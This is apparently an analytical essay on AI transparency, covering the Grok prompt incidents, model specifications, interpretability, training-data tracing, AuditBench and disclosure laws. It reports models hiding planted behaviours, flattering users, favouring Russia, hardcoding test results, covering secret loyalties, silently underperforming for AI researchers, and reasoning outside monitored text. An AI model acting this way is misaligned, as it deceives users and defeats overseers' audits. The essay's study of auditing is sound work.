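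Developers were franker in their early papers. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a specific group of people, themselves included, rather than human values in general. They had hired 40 contractors, about half in Southeast Asia and most under 35, and they published the guidelines the contractors followed. Anthropic disclosed that its raters all lived in the United States, that 68 per cent were white, and that it mostly let them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit. It also released about 160,000 of their comparisons. No other developer in the survey released such data for its models.

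Outsiders can use data of this kind to look for values that nobody wrote down. Chalkidis cites research by Obi and colleagues, who examined such datasets and found that most of the values in them concerned getting information, while fewer concerned well-being or civic life. Outsiders could not have learned this from a company's statement that it wants a helpful model.

Only GPT, Claude and Llama ever had detailed disclosures, and the information declined sharply or stopped with later versions of all three. Chalkidis found nothing further about who the raters were for GPT-4 and its successors. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries, but the companies' documents do not acknowledge it.

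Commercial secrecy probably explains part of the decline. Chalkidis also suggests that developers turned their attention to reasoning and tool use, had little new to report about collecting human preferences, and increasingly replaced human judgements with model-generated ones. If a model now does most of the rating, the age and nationality of human raters matter less, and the instructions given to the model matter more.

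A low grade in the survey means that a company published little, not that its aims were bad. One person did all the grading. The survey leaves out the fully open OLMo, so it cannot show whether the most open developers explain their values better. It covers three open-weight families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which are the three whose documents don't identify who chose the objectives.

### Grok and its published prompts

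Grok is the best-documented case of a gap between stated and actual aims, partly because xAI was at times unusually open about it. Musk promoted the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking". xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 users of X found an instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed it, and Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved and argued that the system was working as it should.

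Users saw the exact wording of Grok's prompt, so they did not have to infer a bias from its answers, and xAI could hardly deny it. But the prompt could not show who had wanted the change or why, and the public had only Babuschkin's word on those points.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, Musk's country of birth, in answers to unrelated questions. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got an answer about violence against white farmers. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who had made the change. People could notice the problem without reading the prompt because the answers were absurd. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa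 might have lasted much longer.

xAI responded by promising stricter review of changes, a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files together with a history of changes. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) reported that the instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", and that Anthropic was the only other major AI company it had checked that made its prompts public.

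The arrangement failed within two months. In early July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison, in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, at first suspected a line in the published prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI then blamed different text, including a sentence telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), noted that this sentence was not in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt there automatically.

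An incomplete disclosure can be worse than an obvious gap, since the published prompts had led a careful reader to the wrong line. Even the missing text may not have been the whole explanation. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small change to the prompt would push other companies' models into such language. If Bicking was right, part of the cause was how xAI had trained Grok, and the company had published very little about that.

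That same week, xAI released Grok 4, whose behavior showed that an owner's views can influence a chatbot without any written instruction. When users asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its work log sometimes included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango. The published prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides.

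Willison attributed this to the model having learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. The company gave a similar account, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for those of xAI or Musk. By 15 July xAI had added a line requiring "independent analysis" to the prompt and said it was also preparing a fix to the underlying model. Outsiders could read the new line but could not inspect the fix.

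### The repository after 2025

xAI appears to have stopped maintaining the repository in November 2025. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025) reported on 20 November that the company had updated the prompts three days earlier. Grok was then telling users of X that Musk could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a chatbot misbehave, although The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* noted that many of the questions had been open-ended.

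In January 2026 a reporter found that the published safety rules were two months old. In about May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's repository, showed no changes for six months. Both observations are consistent with a last update in mid-November 2025. In April 2026 Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that published the prompts for its chat products. Unless xAI has resumed updates since the spring, the repository contains nothing about Grok 4.6, which came out in August.

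Reporters could examine even old rules. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (2026) found that the published rules forbade sexual material involving children, but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when people asked for images of young women. The article could therefore criticise the rule as well as the images. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* also reported that Grok's own website was exposing the prompts for several characters, including one instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories.

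In July 2026 the company again responded to a scandal with openness. Security researchers had found that Grok Build, its tool for programmers, uploaded users' entire code repositories to the company's storage. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) describes one test in which the task required 192 kilobytes of data and the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 27,800 times as much. The tool kept uploading repositories even after users switched off the setting that let the company use their data to improve its models. Musk promised to delete everything the company had collected, and the company published the tool's code.

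Readers of the code could confirm that the upload function was still there but disabled, but they could not confirm the deletion because it concerned files on the company's own machines. Huxiu adds that a switch on the company's servers controls the uploads, so the company could in theory turn them back on without changing the program on users' computers. The release was also a single version with no history, so readers could not see when the company had added the function or what reasons its engineers had recorded.

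Users, bloggers, journalists and independent researchers noticed nearly all of these problems, usually from Grok's behavior. The February instruction was the only problem people found by reading the prompt. Publishing prompts therefore helped people detect misconduct but was seldom necessary for it. It mattered more for finding the cause, which required the complete prompts. An auditor with confidential access to every prompt in use would have seen the July text that was missing from the public repository. But an auditor who checked only the prompts would have missed Grok 4's searches, which ordinary users found by asking it questions.

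### The specifications of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than xAI by publishing long model specifications, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its model Claude, and the users. It says Claude should give their instructions different degrees of trust and also consider the interests of people outside the conversation. Claude may consider legal or reputational harm that its conduct could cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. For example, it should help a journalist with a critical article about Anthropic as readily as with one about another firm.

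OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, sets out a chain of command in which the company's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of users. The model should not pursue goals beyond those in its instructions, and the document specifically rules out pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself.

Under both documents, the model should thus not promote its maker's commercial interests in conversation, but the maker still sets the rules. Both also give the people who instruct the model priority over everyone else it affects. When an employer screens CVs with Claude or GPT, a job applicant is a stakeholder but not a principal. The model may consider the applicant's interests, but the applicant has no authority to instruct it and no formal say in how either company writes its document.

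Outsiders can check some of this. They can ask a chatbot to criticise its maker and a rival, then compare the answers. They can also see whether a new version of the document drops an earlier commitment. But they cannot tell from the text how much of the training followed it, or whether other goals shaped the model too. A specification also may not cover every model a company runs. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones.

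The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a rating of AI companies, found no disclosed system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In August 2025 Willison noticed that GPT-5 knew the date without being told, which showed that it received hidden instructions even when a programmer supplied a system prompt. Another user extracted what seemed to be the text, which included a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Although that setting looks harmless, programmers were building products on a model without knowing all the instructions it received.

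Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products, with an archive that starts in July 2024. Willison turned the archive into a revision history to see what had changed between two versions of Claude. The Future of Life Institute notes that the archive does not cover updates for programmers who connect to Claude through their own software or include descriptions of the tools available to the model. In June 2026 a Fortune headline reported accusations of "secret sabotage" against Anthropic because Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers.

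The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives some idea of what a fuller description would contain. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that signatories commit to describing the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The list covers what the developer intends but omits the raters and the reward, from which a model can pick up aims that nobody intended.

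### Whether published aims are public relations

A sceptic might dismiss these documents as advertising, since companies write them, choose what to omit and revise them when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers evidence for this view. It concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and it called their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

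A written aim can be useful even if it is insincere, because it gives critics a standard to hold the company to. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, critics could judge it against his promise of a truth-seeking chatbot, without needing a general theory of how chatbots should behave. xAI conceded that the searches were not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Critics can apply a standard too hastily, though. When Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, seemed to be hiding its system prompt, Willison quoted Babuschkin's earlier statement that users should be able to see what xAI asked Grok to do. Willison later added that the apparent concealment might have been a display fault.

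The hospital vendor's promise to put patients first sets a standard, even though it was no evidence of honesty. A patient who finds an instruction to increase billing can show a court or a newspaper that the vendor broke its word, which makes a penalty more likely. An honest vendor benefits too, because it can point to the rule it followed if critics accuse it unfairly.

For this to work, the aim has to be specific. It is hard to prove that a chatbot is less than maximally truth-seeking, but easy to prove that it breaks a rule against consulting its owner's posts. The company also has to keep to the standard it sets. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reporting on the same index, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Critics could document the retreat because the commitments were in writing, but this did not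 prevent it.

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, which calls on all AI companies to release their prompts and specifications, rightly argues that if OpenAI had put something sinister in its specification, "we would know". But a company could leave a sinister aim out of the document and train the model towards it anyway, and finding it would then take experiments on the model itself. Still, the engineers who carried out that training would know that the published specification was false, and any of them could tell a journalist.

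## Knowing the data and the algorithms

Someone who suspects that a model serves an undisclosed aim can look for evidence in the model's answers, weights, training code and training data. How much they find depends on their skill and money as well as their access, and a method that exposes one kind of problem may miss another.

### What each part can reveal

Suppose that doctors at the hospital think the vendor's system recommends too many scans for insured patients. The simplest check is to enter pairs of invented patients who differ only in their insurance, and count how often the system recommends a scan for one and not the other. A clear difference over several hundred pairs would be strong evidence that insurance affects the recommendations, whatever the vendor had written about putting patients first. But querying a system shows only how it treats the inputs that people try, so it can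 miss behaviour in situations nobody thought to test. It also doesn't show the cause. The system might favour insured patients because of an instruction, because of how the vendor rewarded it, or because it learned from old records in which doctors ordered fewer scans for people who could not pay.

With access to the weights, specialists working for the hospital could examine the calculations that turn a question into an answer. A model passes its input through many layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The specialists could test whether these activations represent the patient's insurance, even when the answer doesn't mention it. They could then alter the activations that represent insurance and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the system uses insurance to decide, but the experiment won't show why it learned to do so.

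Training code is better evidence of incentives. If the vendor used reinforcement learning, the training code contains or refers to a formula that scores each recommendation, and the vendor would struggle to explain away a term that adds points for revenue. The code also shows which records the vendor filtered out before training. It is less informative when the score comes from a reward model, because the code does not contain the raters' preferences. The system may also have learned something different from what the formula rewarded.

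Examining the data shows where it came from and what it leaves out. If the records came from clinics that paid doctors for each scan, the system may have learned to favour scans by imitating those doctors, without the vendor intending it. A count would show whether the data included many patients over 80. If it included very few, the hospital would know to test the system on elderly patients before relying on it. A low count wouldn't prove that the system fails these patients, since a model can sometimes generalise well from younger ones.

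### Why weights cannot be read like source code

In a conventional program, a programmer could write a rule that recommends a scan whenever the patient has insurance, and anyone who read the source code could find it. A neural network has no such line of code because its behavior depends on numbers called weights, which start out random and are all adjusted repeatedly during training until the model performs well. A preference for insured patients might be spread across millions of weights, each of which also helps with unrelated tasks. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, quotes co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

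Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers in a model do. In an early paper, Elhage and colleagues compared this work to turning a compiled program, a list of instructions for a machine, back into source code that people can read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post about recent progress, quotes the comparison. The task is harder than the comparison suggests. Unlike a compiled program, a model never had source code in which somebody intended each part to do something, so researchers can't be sure that a description in human terms exists to recover.

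A neuron is a single unit in the network whose activation rises when certain patterns occur in the input. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, so researchers can't interpret a model's activity by giving each neuron one label. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, researchers found a neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a set of features that are meant to be easier to interpret.

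### Interpretability at the end of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish this picture, argued that it was largely wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the confusing neurons of InceptionV1 to flaws in its design and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, suggest that roughly 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

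Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

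The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent may differ so much because they measure different things. Knowing what usually activates each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of neurons produce an output together, just as knowing employees' job titles doesn't explain how they reached a decision together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question, and warns that the percentages change with the threshold for saying that a neuron has one job.

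The dispute depends on open weights. Cammarata could study Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3 because their developers had released the weights, and people outside Goodfire can check the results on the same models. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on closed models whose architecture is secret.

An outsider with the weights can also produce a convincing but false explanation. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis detected activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some were bound to give a positive result by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several popular ways of explaining models, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise yield plausible explanations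 even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. A careless analysis would make the hospital more likely to accuse an innocent vendor.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile lowered their ambitions for interpretability. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, which has proved difficult. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety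 within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

As one of Lindsey's reasons implies, access to a model's internals becomes more important if models do more of their reasoning in their activations without writing it down. Many developers watch for trouble by reading the steps a model writes before it answers, and people who see only that text would miss more of the reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

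Translating activations into words has worked better than explaining whole networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly. Training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked important findings by other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the technique revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Someone who read only its answers could have wrongly assumed that it would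 behave as well outside tests.

Lindsey reports that such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Outsiders have some of them too, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, with code and a public demonstration, that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. People can use these tools on any model whose weights they can download, but only Anthropic can use them on Claude.

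### What fully open models make possible

Researchers need the training data to find out where a model learned what it knows, because even a perfect reading of the weights would not show this. Ai2 has repeatedly published its own data. In *Dolma* (2024), it released a collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a small model trained on it, OLMo-1B, which performed about as well as other models of its size. In November 2025, it released the Olmo 3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, along with the data and checkpoints from each stage of training. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had released Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters, that September.

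Apertus shows how open materials can let people check a developer's promises. Its makers say they left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even if the request came after the text had been collected. They published the programs that assemble the training data, so a website's owner, with technical help, can check whether these programs remove the site. The owner of a website that may have been used to train a closed model can only rely on what the company says.

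Researchers can also use open data to find out whether a model's training data included the questions in a test, or which languages and sources make up most of that data. But fully open models are much smaller than the leading ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. What researchers learn about a small model may not hold for a large one.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

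The most accessible way to use open data is a search tool that Ai2 built for its earlier OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. For the largest of these models, OLMo 2 32B, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all the data for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that works like a dictionary. Ai2 sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the computer opens the sorted list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point, and discards the half that can't contain it. It then repeats this with the remaining half. In principle, about 42 such steps are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions.

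1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the data.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, which gives long or unusual phrases the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each remaining stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely their subject matches the conversation.

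The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlighted the sentence and listed training documents that contained the same words. A user could open one, read the surrounding text and follow the address of the web page it came from. That would help the user judge whether the source was reliable, though a match doesn't prove that the statement is true.

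The tool also produced a finding that nobody could have reached without the data. OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One step was to calculate how many ways there are to choose 4 things from 10:

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

Liu and colleagues found a line that OLMo produced verbatim in the data from the last stage of its training. A person with only the weights could have seen OLMo produce the line, but could not have known that it was in the training data. This matters to anyone who uses test results to judge whether a model can reason, because some of what looks like reasoning may be recall.

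The match doesn't prove that OLMo recited the line. The calculation is standard, so a model might work it out for itself, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. Other techniques try to estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they need too much computing to run on trillions of tokens. Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, so for longer passages the tool often no longer ranked the true source first.

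A company could offer a similar service without publishing its data. Liu and colleagues note that the tool works for any model if whoever runs the service has all the training data. OpenAI, for instance, could let people search for passages without giving them the whole collection. Users would then have to trust that the index was complete, whereas they can check this with OLMo.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much these kinds of access help someone who is looking for a hidden problem. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in models, so they knew in advance what there was to find. One model flattered its users, another quietly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy, and a third gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

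The researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to show each behaviour, for a total of 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. Because the models tended to reveal the behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method.

The investigator was an AI agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 working without human help. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran 16 investigations for each model with each choice of tool, or 896 per tool.

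| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the investigator can do with it | Reads or changes internals? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold conversations and set the system prompt | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Have the model continue raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| User simulation, with a helper | Have the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
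| Prefilling, with a helper | Choose the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| The same three, without a helper | As above | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Read the results of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alter activations to push the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the answers. With its help, the investigator did much better than with ordinary chat. Tools that read or changed the model's internals never matched the best of the other tools. On the easiest group of models, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession.

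An ordinary chat user has none of the additional tools. Even the first row of the table overstates this user's access, because the company behind a chatbot usually writes the system prompt. The three best tools can be used without having the weights, so a company could let approved auditors use them on its own machines. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it can use them without permission.

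AuditBench therefore gives only qualified support to the claim that more access yields more knowledge. Text completion achieved nothing by itself but gave an advantage when the helper supplied good prompts. The team didn't test a helper that wrote ordinary chat messages in bulk (Petri came closest), so the results don't show how much of the gain came from access and how much from assistance. Some tools hurt performance in these tests, although in theory additional access can never hurt because an investigator can ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations.

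The investigator often failed to use the tools and evidence it had. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the investigator never tried it. Other tools distracted it. For example, models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions. Sometimes it had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features about programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

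Reading a model's internals helped in some cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool picked out features about regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 without access to the model's internals. No internal tool exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User simulation did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when it had to write the user's side of a conversation.

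The results for the hardest models should worry anyone who relies on audits. These models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and were strongly trained not to confess it. Average success across the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The measure is also lenient, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true.

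The AuditBench results, including the poor performance of internal tools, may not hold for other models, tools or investigators. All the main tests used one underlying model, and the team had trained each behaviour into it separately, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. The investigator was a small model, and a better one might use the same tools more effectively. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that on a different test, agents with their activation-to-text tool outperformed those without it, even when they had no access to the training data.

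Inspecting training data can reveal problems that questioning a model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models with a hidden loyalty to one person. Auditors without access to the models' internals detected nothing unless they knew who the beneficiary was, and only a little when they did. Another AI model flagged examples of the loyalty when it screened small samples of the training data, although Lamerton and Roger warn that more carefully disguised data might pass. A regulator or a hired auditor could do this screening, so the result favours giving someone access to the data, but not necessarily the public.

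### Too much to read, and too much to publish

The data used to train OLMo 2 is all public, but nobody has read all of it. A person who spent one second on each document would need a hundred years without sleep. People can therefore only search the data, count things in it or read samples.

Samples find common problems and miss rare ones. If a fraction *p* of the documents is objectionable, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

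1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one document in a thousand is objectionable, a sample of 100 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. If only one in a million is objectionable, a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 3 million. An AI model can read that many, but it has to be able to recognise the problem. Searching works better for things people can name in advance, such as their own address or the title of a book they wrote. Omissions are harder to find because someone has to think of what should be there. A hospital can count its elderly patients because medical records give their ages, but web pages aren't labelled with the age or income of the people they describe.

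Publishing training data also harms some of the people it is meant to serve. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes copyrighted text and personal information in the training data easier to find. A tool that lets a woman discover that a model learned from a page with her home address also lets a stalker find that page. A hospital can't publish its patients' records. A developer that releases copyrighted books may be distributing them illegally, and one that only lists them gives the publishers evidence for a lawsuit.

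For these reasons, many stakeholders will get something less than the data itself. A summary, which European law already requires for general-purpose models, can name the main sources but can't show whether a particular page was included. A search service can show this, but it would need to limit what strangers can look up about one another. A hospital might let an auditor work with medical records on its premises and publish only totals, such as the number of patients in each age group.

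The remaining obstacle is a shortage of people who can do the work. Ai2's search tool needs a server with 64 processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which a university can afford but a tenants' association probably can't. Interpretability requires rarer skills. Even Sheshadri and colleagues, who specialise in it, had to filter the output of some internal tools several times before their investigator could use it. Automated investigators may reduce the shortage, since anyone can download the one from AuditBench and run it on an open-weight model. A patients' group using it would still need someone who could tell a real finding from a false confession.

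## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Even the best investigators depend on what developers let them see. Researchers at several American universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

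### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. A company earns a point for making the information public, even if the information reflects badly on it.

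The team approached 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. The team wrote reports on six others from public documents and used an AI agent to look for material it had missed. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then correct the record or publish more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

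IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Every company published its terms of use, and twelve published tests of their models' abilities. Only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Eight earned no points for describing the size or make-up of their training data, and none reported how much that data overlapped with the tests they used to advertise their models. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the advertised scores reflected memorised answers.

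### How much of the fall is real

The two averages are hard to compare because only nine indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted 36 others from the old list, often making them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for loosely describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

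The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time, and all four scored below average. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. A change in how the team gathered information may explain some of the rest. In 2024 every company wrote its own report and could disclose new information in it, but in 2025 six companies did not write one, so the researchers gathered what information they could find.

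Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to build its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. Meta wrote its own report in both years and still lost 29 points, though stricter questions may explain part of the drop. The index is more reliable for comparing companies in a single year than for tracking how the industry changes over time.

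### Releasing weights without explaining the model

Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their leading model. Two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, an American company that kept its weights closed, scored 72. Releasing weights and disclosing how a model was made are thus separate choices, and the best-known open-weight developers made only the first. DeepSeek earned no points for information on who uses its model, what effects it has or how the company monitors it after release. A developer can't see what people do with copies on their own machines, but it can earn points on the index by saying so.

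The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and therefore ask for assurances about its data and testing. If so, these customers obtained information because they already had leverage: they could buy elsewhere. The argument for disclosure usually runs the other way, with information giving people leverage. The pattern has exceptions, such as Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses but scored 39, and thirteen companies are too few to settle the matter. But it suggests that the public learns so little because it has no contract to withhold.

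### Three legal duties

People without that kind of leverage need a law to give it to them. The European Union and California have the main disclosure laws that apply to the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act, training summary | California, AB 2013 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system and offers it to Californians | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue |
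| What they must disclose | A summary of the training content, on an official template | A high-level summary of the datasets, on 12 topics | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, a report on each new frontier model, and serious safety incidents |
| To whom | The public | The public | The public, except for incidents, which go to the state's emergency office |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | None of its own, though the state could probably sue under its law on unfair competition | Up to $1 million per violation |
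| Since when | August 2025 for new models, with fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

All three laws leave out many systems that make decisions about people. The hospital vendor's program is neither a general-purpose model nor a generator of text or images, so its maker would probably not have to disclose anything to the public under any of them. The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, but those mostly require developers to inform regulators and the organisations that use a system.

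### The European summary and its open-source exemptions

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. A company must state the kinds and approximate amounts of data, the date it stopped collecting, the programs it used to copy websites, and the sites those programs visited.

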